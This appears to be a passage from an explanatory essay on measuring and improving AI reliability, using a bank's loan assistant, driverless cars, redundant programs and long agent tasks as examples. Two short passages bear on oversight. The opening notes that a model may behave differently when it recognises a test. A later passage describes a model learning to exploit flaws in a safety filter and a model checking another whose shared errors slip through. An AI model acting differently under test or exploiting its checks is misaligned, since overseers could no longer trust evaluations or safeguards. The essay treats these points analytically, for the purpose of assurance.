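A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, so the tests it recognises are not evidence about its behaviour in use. If the bank's assistant recognises 80 per cent of 3,000 test questions, only the other 600 count, and they support a limit of one failure in 200 instead of one in 1,000. The bank doesn't know the true percentage, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. The bank could avoid much of the problem by recording real conversations and checking a random sample, but customers would already have received any false answers.

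### Driverless cars

Driverless cars have the longest public record of any AI system whose failures can kill. In 2016, the research organisation RAND calculated how far they would have to drive to show that they were as safe as human drivers. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. By the formula above, a fleet would have to drive 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) miles, or about 275 million, without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than 12 years to cover that distance.

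Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has now driven almost that far. Its cars had covered 271 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so researchers could draw conclusions about them much earlier. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper by Waymo's own researchers, compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same areas. It found 85 per cent fewer suspected serious injuries for Waymo, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*.

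An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, followed in July 2026. It covered about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Human drivers would have had about 203 crashes over that distance. The driverless cars had 64, a difference far too large to be chance.

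In the IIHS study, the measured failure rate also depended on what counted as a failure. Driverless-car companies had to report even trivial contacts to the government, while human drivers report only about half of their crashes to the police. The researchers therefore had to judge which driverless crashes a human driver would probably have reported. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers* reports that only 22 per cent of 736 incidents, from several companies, met that standard. Results also varied between cities. Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent below the human rate in Phoenix, 35 per cent below it in San Francisco and 4 per cent above it in Austin, where the sample was small.

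The following table compares these results with Waymo's own figures for serious crashes and with the national death rate that RAND used. Waymo reports 95 per cent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had. That is a reduction of 55 crashes, which implies about 3 instead of about 58.

| Outcome | Driverless miles | Expected at the human rate | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
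| Crash reportable to police | 50 million | 203 | 64 |
| Crash with serious injury or death | 271 million | about 58 | about 3 |
| Death | 271 million | about 3 | at least 1 |

Even with a count as small as three serious crashes, the fleet's rate is very probably less than a seventh of the human rate that Waymo uses for comparison. If the fleet's true average for this distance were more than about eight, a count of three or fewer would occur less than 5 per cent of the time.

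The same mileage supports a much weaker conclusion about deaths. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a 2026 report on tucson.com, describes a fatal crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and was hit by another car. Waymo's car may not have been to blame, but Waymo's comparisons and the human death rate both include crashes regardless of fault. Even if this were the only death, a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have at most one death over this distance about one time in five. With one death, RAND's test would require about 435 million miles instead of 275 million. The national rate is also only a rough standard, because it includes country roads and motorways. Clubic notes that Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to assess fatal crashes separately.

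Deaths may well have fallen by a similar proportion to serious crashes. But inferring this from the fall in serious crashes assumes that a serious crash involving a driverless car is no more likely to be fatal than one involving a human driver, and software might have a rare fault that leads mainly to very severe crashes.

Critics also object that human drivers include people in old cars without automatic emergency braking, so some of the benefit might come from modern equipment and not from the driving software. But newer equipment explains little of the difference. In an analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of the latest cars with driver-assistance systems, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).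 Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports another objection, from Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, that combined statistics can understate unusual failures and minor incidents. He is right that an average doesn't show how a car will behave in a particular rare situation.

The record also covers only the conditions in which the cars drove. According to Quartz (2026), these were city streets that Waymo had mapped in advance. In May 2026, the company paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to improve how its cars handle construction sites. Waymo also updated its software many times during those 271 million miles, so the record combines the results of many versions. It is good evidence that the company's way of developing and updating its cars has worked so far, but applying it to the next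 version requires assuming that the update doesn't make the cars more dangerous.

### Adding earlier evidence

RAND's calculation ignores everything engineers know about the cars before they drive on public roads. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) combines this knowledge with the test record using conservative Bayesian inference. An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a probability for every possible failure rate. Engineers can rarely justify so much detail, and when a test produces few or no failures, the details they invent can determine the result. With the conservative method, engineers supply only a few statements they can defend, and the calculation assumes the worst about everything else.

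Suppose engineers have confidence θ, before road testing, that their car's death rate is no higher than ε, which is a hundredth of the human rate p. They want to show that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. If n test miles pass without a death, the worst prior distribution has two parts:

- Probability θ is at ε, the highest rate that the engineers' statement allows.
- Probability 1 − θ is just above p. There the claim is false, but a car with that failure rate is as likely as possible to pass the test.

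After the test, the odds that the claim is true are θ/(1 − θ) · exp((p − ε)n). A confidence of 95 per cent means odds of 19 to 1, so

n = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ)/(p − ε).

| Confidence before the test | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues compare the first and third of these figures with RAND's 275 million. Strong earlier evidence reduces the required distance to a quarter of RAND's figure, while weak evidence increases it. The last row follows from the method, since engineers who are already 95 per cent confident need no test to reach that level.

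The result therefore depends on whether the engineers can justify their initial confidence. This is difficult with neural networks, because engineers usually cannot prove that a network will drive correctly. Zhao and colleagues suggest relying on a separate, simpler safety system that can stop the car and that engineers can verify by conventional methods. Its failures would also have to be sufficiently independent of the main software's failures. Even then, 90 per cent confidence that a car is a hundred times safer than a human driver is a bold claim to make before the car has driven on a public road. The method also cannot support a limit below ε, however far the car drives, because the engineers have stated nothing about lower rates.

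Earlier evidence does not shorten testing enough to make the most demanding requirements practical to verify. For a limit of one failure in a billion hours, starting with 90 per cent confidence that the true rate is a hundred times lower than the limit reduces the test from 340,000 years to about 86,000. Earlier evidence makes a practical difference when the required testing is already feasible, as it is for driverless cars.

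Developers can also gather evidence while a system is in use and limit the harm from failures. Salako and Muhammad describe confidence bootstrapping, in which a company starts with a few cars and expands the fleet as the failure-free record grows. If each stage adds a tenth of the distance already driven without a failure, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a rough estimate of t₀/(1.1t₀), or about 91 per cent, for the chance of completing the next stage without one. The bank could introduce its assistant in the same way, first to a few hundred customers whose conversations employees check, and then to more. It would have to go back to a smaller group after any retraining that it couldn't show to be harmless.

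## Combining unreliable components

When engineers can't make a single component reliable enough, or can't show that it is, they often install several and take a majority vote. The bank could buy three loan programs from different suppliers and follow the majority. How much this helps depends on whether the programs fail independently, meaning that a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by another more likely.

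### Voting and common causes

Suppose each program fails on one application in 1,000, so p = 0.001. If the failures are independent, the probability that at least two of the three programs fail on the same application is

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³ ≈ 0.000003.

The majority is therefore wrong about three times in a million, over 300 times less often than a single program.

Now suppose that a tenth of each program's failures are common-cause failures. For example, a credit agency may send the same wrong figure to all three. On one application in 10,000, all three programs fail together and vote unanimously for the wrong decision. The remaining failures are independent and add only 2.4 wrong decisions per million applications.

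| Arrangement | Failures per million if independent | Failures per million if a tenth are common-cause |
|---|---|---|
| One program | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Majority of three | 3 | 102 |
| Majority of five | 0.01 | 100 |

When programs can fail from a common cause, adding a fourth and fifth program barely reduces the failure rate. The failure rate can't fall below the rate of common-cause failures, however many programs vote.

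Redundancy has worked well in hardware because parts wear out at different times. Butler and Finelli consider it reasonable to assume that computers in separate boxes with separate power supplies fail independently. But every copy of a program has the same bugs, so all the copies fail on the same inputs. In the late 1970s, researchers proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification and a vote among the programs' outputs decides the result. They hoped that the teams would make different mistakes.

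### Twenty-seven programs

Knight and Leveson tested this hope in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. After each program passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran it on a million random inputs and compared its outputs with those of a carefully checked reference program.

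The programs were good, with six that never failed and an average failure rate of 0.0007. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 127 expected if failures were independent. Eight programs failed at once on two of the inputs.

Some of the shared faults were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic. But angles of 0.001 and 0.002 radians both have a cosine of 1.00000 to five decimal places, so they can compare as equal after rounding. Three points lie on a line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and other programmers forgot one of these two cases. The programmer with the most experience of such systems shared several faults with others.

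Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and some of his former students objected that the experiment measured a casual classroom process. They argued that a more rigorous method would have removed most of the faults. Their own experiment used six programs in six languages. Of the 82 faults found before acceptance, only one pair was identical.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that reported failure rates, and that they could find no test of independence in the UCLA work. Counting identical faults does not test independence, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They also cited a NASA study of 20 programs that used a method close to UCLA's. Its team, which included one of their critics, had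 rejected independence as well.

Knight and Leveson have the stronger argument about independence, but another objection has some merit. They counted a vote as failed whenever most of the programs were wrong, even if the wrong outputs differed. A critic replied that a system gives a wrong result only if the errors match. For an interceptor that has to launch, disagreement is also a failure, but the bank can send the application to a loan officer when its programs disagree, so only matching errors would do harm.

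Voting still greatly reduced failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Single programs failed on average 700 times in a million, and groups of three failed about 40 times in a million. If the programs had failed independently, the rate for groups of three would have been about one in a million.

### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained why separate work doesn't produce independent failures. Let θ(x) be the share of all the programs that programmers might write for a task which fail on input x. If the bank picks two of these programs at random, both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs gives

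P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term is the value expected if the components fail independently. The second is zero only if every input is equally hard, which is unlikely for any real task.

For example, suppose that one loan application in 100 is unusual, that each program has a 10 per cent chance of getting an unusual one wrong, and that all the programs handle the rest correctly. Each program then fails once in 1,000 applications, as before. But two programs fail together once in 10,000 applications instead of once in a million, and a majority of three fails about 280 times in a million instead of 3. Programs can fail together like this even if the teams that wrote them never communicated or used the same textbook. Knight and Leveson's students gave very similar answers when asked which parts of the problem had been hardest.

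Eckhardt and Lee considered a hypothetical population of programs with an average failure rate of 2 in 10,000. If the versions failed independently, a majority vote among five would bring the failure rate below one in a billion. With a plausible variation in difficulty across inputs, reaching that rate took 17 versions. Voting can also make failure more likely. If 60 per cent of programs fail on some input, a majority of three fails on it about 65 per cent of the time, and that figure approaches 100 per cent as more programs are added.

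The theory describes programs picked at random, so one particular pair may fail together less often than independent programs would. To rely on this, the bank would need evidence about the pair it has bought, and Butler and Finelli show that such evidence is hard to get. Suppose each of three programs fails once in 100,000 hours. If they failed independently, there would be about three coincident failures in 10 billion hours. If the real rate were one in 10 million hours, testers who ran the system for 100 years would still have a 92 per cent chance of seeing no coincident failure. If they then concluded that the programs failed independently, their estimate of the coincident failure rate would be more than 300 times too low.

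Experiments can refute the assumption that programs fail independently, but they can't establish it at very low failure rates. Any two programs that fail together can bring down the system, so testers would have to show that coincident failures are as rare as system failures are allowed to be. Showing this takes as long as testing the whole system.

### Language models that make the same mistake

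Cost was the other obstacle to N-version programming, because three programs cost about three times as much as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made programs much cheaper to write, and that people have started to generate many versions from one specification. People also put the same question to several models and take the most common answer.

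Asking one model the same question repeatedly and taking the majority answer removes only some of its errors. Suppose the model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 80 per cent of the time, and each attempt is independent. The majority of 15 attempts is then right 99.6 per cent of the time. On a question that the model gets right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right 21 per cent of the time. Combining different models would help if they tended to get different questions wrong.

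Researchers measuring whether models make the same mistakes have to allow for accuracy, because two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time must agree on at least 80 per cent of questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) therefore measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Models did so more often if they came from the same developer, shared an architecture or were individually more accurate. The paper also discusses a similarity measure by Goel and colleagues (2025), which accounts for shared correct answers and the probabilities that models assign to each option.

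A test on Colombian law suggests that shared errors can make voting less reliable. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. The paper attributes this gap to correlated errors. They must be a large part of the reason, but a vote that counts weak and strong models equally could do worse than the best model even without them.

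At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, and the paper infers from this that the models collectively know the answers. That inference is generous, because if each question had four options, at least one of 15 people guessing at random would be right almost 99 per cent of the time.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o (released in 2024), Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between each pair of models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Earlier research on human forecasters typically found 0.1 to 0.3. If forecasters are equally good and each pair's errors have correlation ρ, averaging N forecasts multiplies the variance of the error by ρ + (1 − ρ)/N. Averaging three forecasts therefore reduces the typical error by 32 per cent if ρ is 0.2, but by only 8 per cent if ρ is 0.77.

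The comparison with people is rough, because the human figures come from different questions. Some of the correlation may also reflect luck. If two forecasters correctly give a fair coin a 50 per cent chance of landing heads, both will be off by the same amount in the same direction however it lands.

### One model checking another

The bank might use a second model to check its assistant's answers. Suppose each model is wrong on 5 per cent of questions. If their errors were independent, at most 0.25 per cent of answers would be wrong and still get past the checker. But if the checker shares 60 per cent of the assistant's mistakes, 3 per cent of answers are wrong and get past it.

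The shared errors also distort the bank's records. The checker flags only 2 per cent of answers as false, so if the bank took that figure as the assistant's failure rate, it would underestimate the rate by more than half. Knight and Leveson criticised an older form of this practice, in which testers ran two programs on many inputs and assumed the output was correct whenever the programs agreed.

Replacing both models with better ones still helps. If each is wrong on 2 per cent of questions and they share 80 per cent of their errors, false answers get through on 1.6 per cent of questions, down from 3 per cent. But the checker now removes only a fifth of the assistant's errors, instead of two-fifths.

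### A backup simple enough to be perfect

Common causes of failure and hard inputs limit how much reliability a second complex program can add. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) shows that a very simple second system avoids much of this difficulty. Its main example is the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where the protection software has about 100,000 lines and nobody could plausibly claim it has no faults. A simple hard-wired system backs it up, and either can shut down the reactor.

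Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. A fails on a given demand with probability pA. B is "perfect" if it would never fail to act when it should, however long it ran, and pB is the probability that it is not perfect. The argument has three steps:

1. The system fails only if A fails and B is imperfect.
2. Assume the worst about an imperfect B, which is that it fails every time A does.
3. B's imperfection doesn't depend on the demand, so it reveals nothing about whether A will fail on this one. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied.

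This gives

P(system fails) ≤ pA × pB.

A hard input makes A more likely to fail, but it doesn't make B more likely to contain a fault. With two complex channels, assessors would have to multiply the two failure rates and add the covariance of θ for the two channels, which measures how far the same inputs are hard for both. Assessors rarely know this covariance, which could even be negative if each channel did best on the inputs where the other did worst.

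Assessors have to estimate pA and pB, and a misunderstanding about what the system should do could affect both channels. Littlewood and Rushby add a term C for such common causes, so the bound becomes about C + pA × pB. They consider C = 10⁻⁵, pA = 10⁻³ and pB = 10⁻² plausible and cautious, which gives 2 × 10⁻⁵, or one failure in 50,000 demands. Showing this with 99 per cent confidence by testing alone would take about 230,000 demands without a failure, compared with about 4,600 to show A's limit of 10⁻³.

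The least well-supported number is pB. Testers can count failures, but the probability that a design has no faults is a judgement based on proofs, reviews and tests, and Littlewood and Rushby admit that nobody has experience in assessing it. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later extended the approach to a "quasi-perfect" channel in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*. Common causes set a further limit. If pA and pB were both 10⁻⁴, their product would be one in 100 million, but C would keep the total at about one in 100,000.

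An incident in 2005 shows how a common cause can defeat a backup. Two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the one the system had rated healthier couldn't send its commands. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but its warning took effect only if both computers had failed. The designers' mistake about how to rate a computer's health therefore disabled both the pumps and the alarm.

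### Where AI systems can have such a backup

The bank's filter against excessive loans can serve as channel B. If the network proposes an excessive loan once in 1,000 applications, and the filter has a 1 per cent chance of being faulty, the bank will make such a loan at most once in 100,000 applications, apart from common causes. The income figure is an obvious common cause. If one applicant in 1,000 overstates it enough to get an excessive loan, C is one in 1,000, and even a perfect filter makes little difference. The bank should therefore give the filter payroll records instead of the applicant's form.

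This arrangement suits AI systems when a short rule can identify the dangerous outputs, the backup has reliable information of its own, and some safe action is always available. Refusing a loan is safe for the bank, though a faulty filter could refuse good loans. A driverless car is harder to protect, because braking suddenly on a busy road can itself cause a crash.

With AI, step 3 of the argument also requires that A doesn't seek out B's faults. A reactor's software doesn't look for flaws in the backup, but a network trained with the filter in place, and rewarded for the loans that get through, might learn to exploit a flaw in it. A dishonest broker might do the same. If A fails whenever B has a fault to exploit, the bound rises from pA × pB to pB, which is one in 100 in this example. The bank can reduce this risk by keeping the filter out of training and having people look for faults in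 it before anyone else does.

For many uses of AI, no simple backup exists. A checker would need roughly as much knowledge as the assistant to recognise a false answer to an open question about debt. It would therefore be a second complex channel with its own errors, many of them probably shared with the assistant. The same is true of judging whether a long contract is fair or whether a program does what its user meant. The bank can still protect part of the task, for example with a short program that compares every interest rate in the assistant's answer with the official list. That would catch a wrong rate but not bad advice about which loan to take.

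## Small errors over long tasks

Voting and backups can make a single decision more reliable, but many tasks are long chains of decisions. Suppose the bank lets its assistant handle whole loan applications as an agent, which means that it works through many steps without a person approving each one. It reads the documents, looks up records, calculates repayments and drafts the contract. If each step has the same probability p of going wrong, and one wrong step ruins the application, the chance of completing n steps is

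(1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 1 per cent, the agent completes 10 steps 90 per cent of the time, 100 steps 37 per cent of the time, and 1,000 steps only once in about 23,000 attempts.

### LeCun's argument

In a lecture at Harvard, *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), the computer scientist Yann LeCun used this formula to argue against language models that write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In his argument, each token has probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers, so an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as answers get longer. In his slides, he calls such models "doomed" and the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". According to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, he presented the formula again in 2025, with the added condition that errors are independent.

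Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but points out that it assumes the error probability is the same at every position, errors are independent, and a model can never recover from one.

Independence matters least. Let pₖ be the probability that step k goes wrong if all the earlier steps went right. Then the chance that all n steps go right is

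(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ),

whether or not errors depend on each other. If every pₖ is at least 1 per cent, this product is at most 0.99ⁿ. LeCun's conclusion therefore needs only the other two assumptions, that the error probability never falls below some fixed level and that errors are permanent.

### Error rates that fall

If pₖ is the chance that an agent fails at step k, its chance of failing at least once is at most p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + …. If pₖ = 0.001/2ᵏ, the sum is 0.001 × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 0.001. An agent with these error rates has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever failing, even if the task never ends.

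This works only if the sum is finite. Since 1 − p is never more than e⁻ᵖ, where e is now the constant 2.718…, the chance of success after n steps is at most exp(−(p₁ + … + pₙ)). If the sum grows without limit, that chance goes to zero. The condition matters most for processes with no planned end, such as repeated self-modification.

For a task of fixed length, an agent can be reliable without its error probability continuing to fall. With a constant error probability of about one in 20 million per step, it can complete a million steps 95 per cent of the time. Even if the sum of the error probabilities grows without limit, it may grow too slowly to matter. If the error probability at step k is 0.01/k, the chance of success approaches zero as the task gets longer, but it is still 87 per cent after a million steps and doesn't fall to 50 per cent until about 10³⁰ steps.

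### Errors that an agent can repair

Miranda proposes a different model, in which a system can go off track and recover. Suppose that at each step it has a 1 per cent chance of going off track if it is on track, and a 20 per cent chance of recovering if it is not. In the long run it is on track 0.2/(0.01 + 0.2) = 95 per cent of the time. The original formula would give it a chance of about 10⁻⁴⁴ of still being on track after 10,000 steps.

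LeCun's definition partly avoids this objection, because it counts a token as an error only if no correct answer can follow it. A model that writes "6" in its working and then corrects it to "5" has not made an error by this definition. But there is then no reason to expect e to be large, or to be the same for a model that checks its work as for one that doesn't. If a model gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time after 20,000 tokens of working, e averages about one in 90,000.

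Miranda suggests testing which model fits real systems better, but reports no results. Rabanser and colleagues provide some relevant evidence from a test in which they caused tool and connection faults with a probability of 20 per cent. If every tool call failed that often and agents could not recover, an agent that made ten calls would succeed about 11 per cent of the time (0.8¹⁰). But most of the models did nearly as well with the faults as without them.

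These faults were easy to notice because the agent received an error message or no reply. An agent's own mistakes usually come without a warning, and some are hard to undo. The most common rule violation in the customer-service tests was charging or refunding the wrong amount, and a bank that has sent money to the wrong person may never get it back. The compounding formula still fits steps that are hard to undo, so the bank gains most by checking them before the agent carries them out.

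### Half-lives and time horizons

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures how their success rate falls as tasks get longer. It defines a task's length as the time a person needs to complete it. An agent's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation of METR's data. In his constant-hazard model, an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute of human working time. Its success rate on a task of length t is then 2^(−t/T₅₀), where T₅₀ is the 50 per cent horizon, so doubling the length squares the success rate. One number determines every other horizon:

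| Required success rate | Horizon as a share of T₅₀ | Horizon if T₅₀ is 4 hours 49 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 32% | 93 minutes |
| 90% | 15% | 44 minutes |
| 99% | 1.5% | 4 minutes |
| 99.9% | 0.14% | 25 seconds |

Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, cuts the time horizon to about a tenth. When Ord wrote, METR had found that horizons were doubling every seven months. At that rate, gaining a nine at a given task length takes about two years. If horizons double every four months, it takes 13 months.

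Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in Ord's data, had horizons of 59 minutes at a 50 per cent success rate and 15 minutes at 80 per cent. The ratio of 0.25 is close enough to the 0.32 predicted by the constant-hazard model, given the noise in the data. The constant-hazard model fits Claude Opus 4.5, released later in 2025, much less well. On METR's original set of tasks, Opus 4.5 had horizons of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent and 27 minutes at 80 per cent, a ratio of about 0.09. The constant-hazard model predicts an 80 per cent horizon of 93 minutes.

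The ratio varies between models. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, fitted curves to METR's published data. Their slopes imply ratios of 0.29 for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 0.27 for its o3 model on the original tasks. On METR's newer set of tasks, the ratio was below 0.25 for nine of the ten models with the longest horizons.

A low ratio means that success drops early and then declines slowly. One explanation is that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. Ord adopted this view in February 2026 and gave up the assumption of a constant hazard. The tasks may also differ in difficulty, a possibility Ord mentioned in his original paper. If 40 per cent of tasks have a half-life of 30 minutes and the other 60 per cent have one of 18 hours, the average success rate is 80 per cent at 27 minutes and 50 per cent at 4 hours 49 minutes. This matches the figures for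 Claude Opus 4.5, although the hazard is constant within every task. The curve flattens because the agent fails most of the longer hard tasks but keeps succeeding on the easy ones.

Zhao proves that such curves cannot distinguish the two explanations. He also cites an analysis by Jonas Moss in which allowing tasks of equal length to differ in difficulty changes the 80 per cent horizon by about a factor of ten. METR's 80 per cent figures therefore depend heavily on the statistical model as well as on the agents.

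### Running the same task twice

Repeated runs can help show whether an agent's hazard changes during a task. If an agent has a constant hazard λ on a task of length t, it succeeds twice in a row with probability e^(−λt) × e^(−λt) = e^(−λ·2t). This is also its chance of succeeding once on an equally difficult task of length 2t. The two probabilities remain equal when averaged over easy and hard tasks, provided the mix is the same at every length. If the hazard fell during a task, two successes in a row would be as likely as one success on a task more than twice as long. If it rose, the equivalent task would be less than twice as long.

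Zhao finds that, for the models with the longest horizons, succeeding on two runs is typically as hard as succeeding on one run of a task only 1.3 to 1.4 times as long. He found no clear evidence in any of his main analyses that the hazard, the risk of failing at each point in a task if the model hasn't failed already, falls as the task goes on. For all five of the leading models on METR's original tasks, the evidence suggests that it rises. It would rise if early mistakes made later ones more likely.

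The evidence for a rising hazard is weaker on the newer tasks. It disappears when Zhao uses only tasks that people were timed completing, or only tasks whose length someone had estimated. The hazard would also appear to rise if difficulty for an agent grew faster than the time people need. Zhao concludes that researchers would have to test the same task at several lengths to find out whether this explains the pattern. The paper is a single-author preprint, and AI assistants did much of the mathematics, although Zhao reports checking the proofs himself.

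Whatever its cause, the tendency of runs to agree is useful. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which all of a model's runs on a task had the same outcome 83 per cent of the time, compared with a predicted rate of about 60 per cent if runs were independent. An agent with a 50 per cent success rate may therefore almost always succeed on some tasks and almost never on others. The bank could test the agent repeatedly on each type of application and give it only the types on which it succeeds every time.

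### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues tested whether errors have to accumulate. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier research, leading models that had to write out the whole solution usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, and almost never with more.

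The researchers made a separate call to a language model for each move. Each call received the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the resulting position. The system repeated the call until one answer had k more votes than any other. If a single call is wrong with probability q, and all the wrong calls give the same wrong answer (the worst case), the vote is wrong with probability

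qᵏ/(qᵏ + (1 − q)ᵏ).

The following table gives the resulting chance of completing the whole puzzle without an error:

| Lead required (k) | q = 1 in 1,000 | q = 1 in 100 | q = 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 35% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 34% | 0% |
| 4 | over 99.9% | 99% | 0% |
| 8 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 98% |

Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before answering, and required a lead of three votes. The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

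The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. When q is 1 per cent, each extra vote of lead makes a wrong step about 99 times less likely. If the system added a vote to the lead whenever the number of completed steps grew tenfold, the error probabilities of all the steps would add up to a finite number, so voting can in principle keep the total risk bounded even for a task that never ends.

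Voting on many moves at once would cost far more than voting on each move separately, because two answers count as the same only if every move matches. With an error rate of 1 per cent per move, a model producing 1,000 moves in one call gets them all right about once in 23,000 attempts. By the paper's formula, the whole task would cost more than 10,000 times as much as with one move per call.

Voting would also fail if a common cause made the same mistake repeat across runs. In a trial of 10,000 steps, each run twice, no step went wrong both times. In the full experiment, a few steps were much harder than the rest, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. The system discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, which reduced the number of steps where the first two votes were both wrong. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10 per cent of the time, compared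 with about 0.1 per cent for shorter ones.

The puzzle suited this method unusually well. The prompt contained a correct strategy, so the model never had to plan. Each call could ignore earlier history because the next move depended only on the position of the disks and the previous move. Each step had exactly one right answer, so the system could count votes by comparing text. The researchers could also measure the error rate beforehand because they knew all the answers. They acknowledge that an ordinary program could solve the puzzle, but they were testing whether language models can carry out many steps, not whether the models can find a strategy.

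Parts of the bank's work are similar, such as copying figures from 10,000 forms into a database. Judging whether a business plan is realistic is different, because two good assessments won't match word for word and nobody knows how to break the judgement into steps that a model usually gets right. Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether there are important tasks that nobody can break down this way. They report promising early results with models that break down the multiplication of large numbers themselves.

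The compounding formula still describes the system in the experiment, but with a much smaller p. Meyerson and colleagues cite research by Sinha and colleagues, who found that models fail at long tasks even when given a correct plan, but that slightly higher accuracy per step can greatly extend the length of task they can manage. By the formula, raising accuracy per step from 99 to 99.9 per cent, which looks like a minor gain on an ordinary test, increases the number of steps that a model completes half the time from 69 to 693.

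### How repeatable and predictable agents are

Outside such puzzles, agents vary a good deal from run to run. *New Paper*, the researchers' announcement of the study by Rabanser and colleagues, gives outcome consistency scores from 30 to 75 per cent. For a model with the same success rate on every task, a score of 30 per cent would mean that 77 per cent of runs had the same outcome, whether success or failure, and a score of 75 per cent would mean that 93 per cent did. The range comes from an early version of the study. According to the published paper, readers found a mistake in that version's consistency calculation, so the exact figures may have changed.

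Much of this variation occurred even though the researchers had set the models, where possible, to choose the most likely next word every time. One cause is that rounding depends on how busy the server is. Agents tended to use the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order, which would make it harder for the bank to audit their work. The amount of computation they used also varied, especially on the general assistant tasks.

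Recent models were more predictable in that their stated confidence matched their average success rate more closely. But on the general assistant tasks, they became no better at telling their successes from their failures, and some of the newest were worse at it. An agent that succeeds on 80 per cent of applications and reports 80 per cent confidence in every one is perfectly calibrated, but that doesn't help the bank decide which applications to send to a loan officer.

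Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability rose moderately on the customer-service tasks and hardly at all on the general assistant tasks, although accuracy improved considerably. Rabanser and colleagues point out that how much this matters depends on how people use an agent. An agent that succeeds 90 per cent of the time may be a useful assistant to an employee who checks its work, but unacceptable when nobody checks it.

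### Feedback and the data-rate theorem

Errors can also grow instead of merely adding up. Control theory, the study of how to steer systems that change over time, has an exact result about how much feedback is then necessary. Let x(t) be a system's deviation from its intended state, and suppose

x(t + 1) = a · x(t) + u(t),

where u(t) is a correction. If a = 2, an uncorrected deviation doubles at every step. The data-rate theorem states that a controller can bring the deviation to zero only if it receives more than log₂|a| bits of information per step, for |a| of at least 1.

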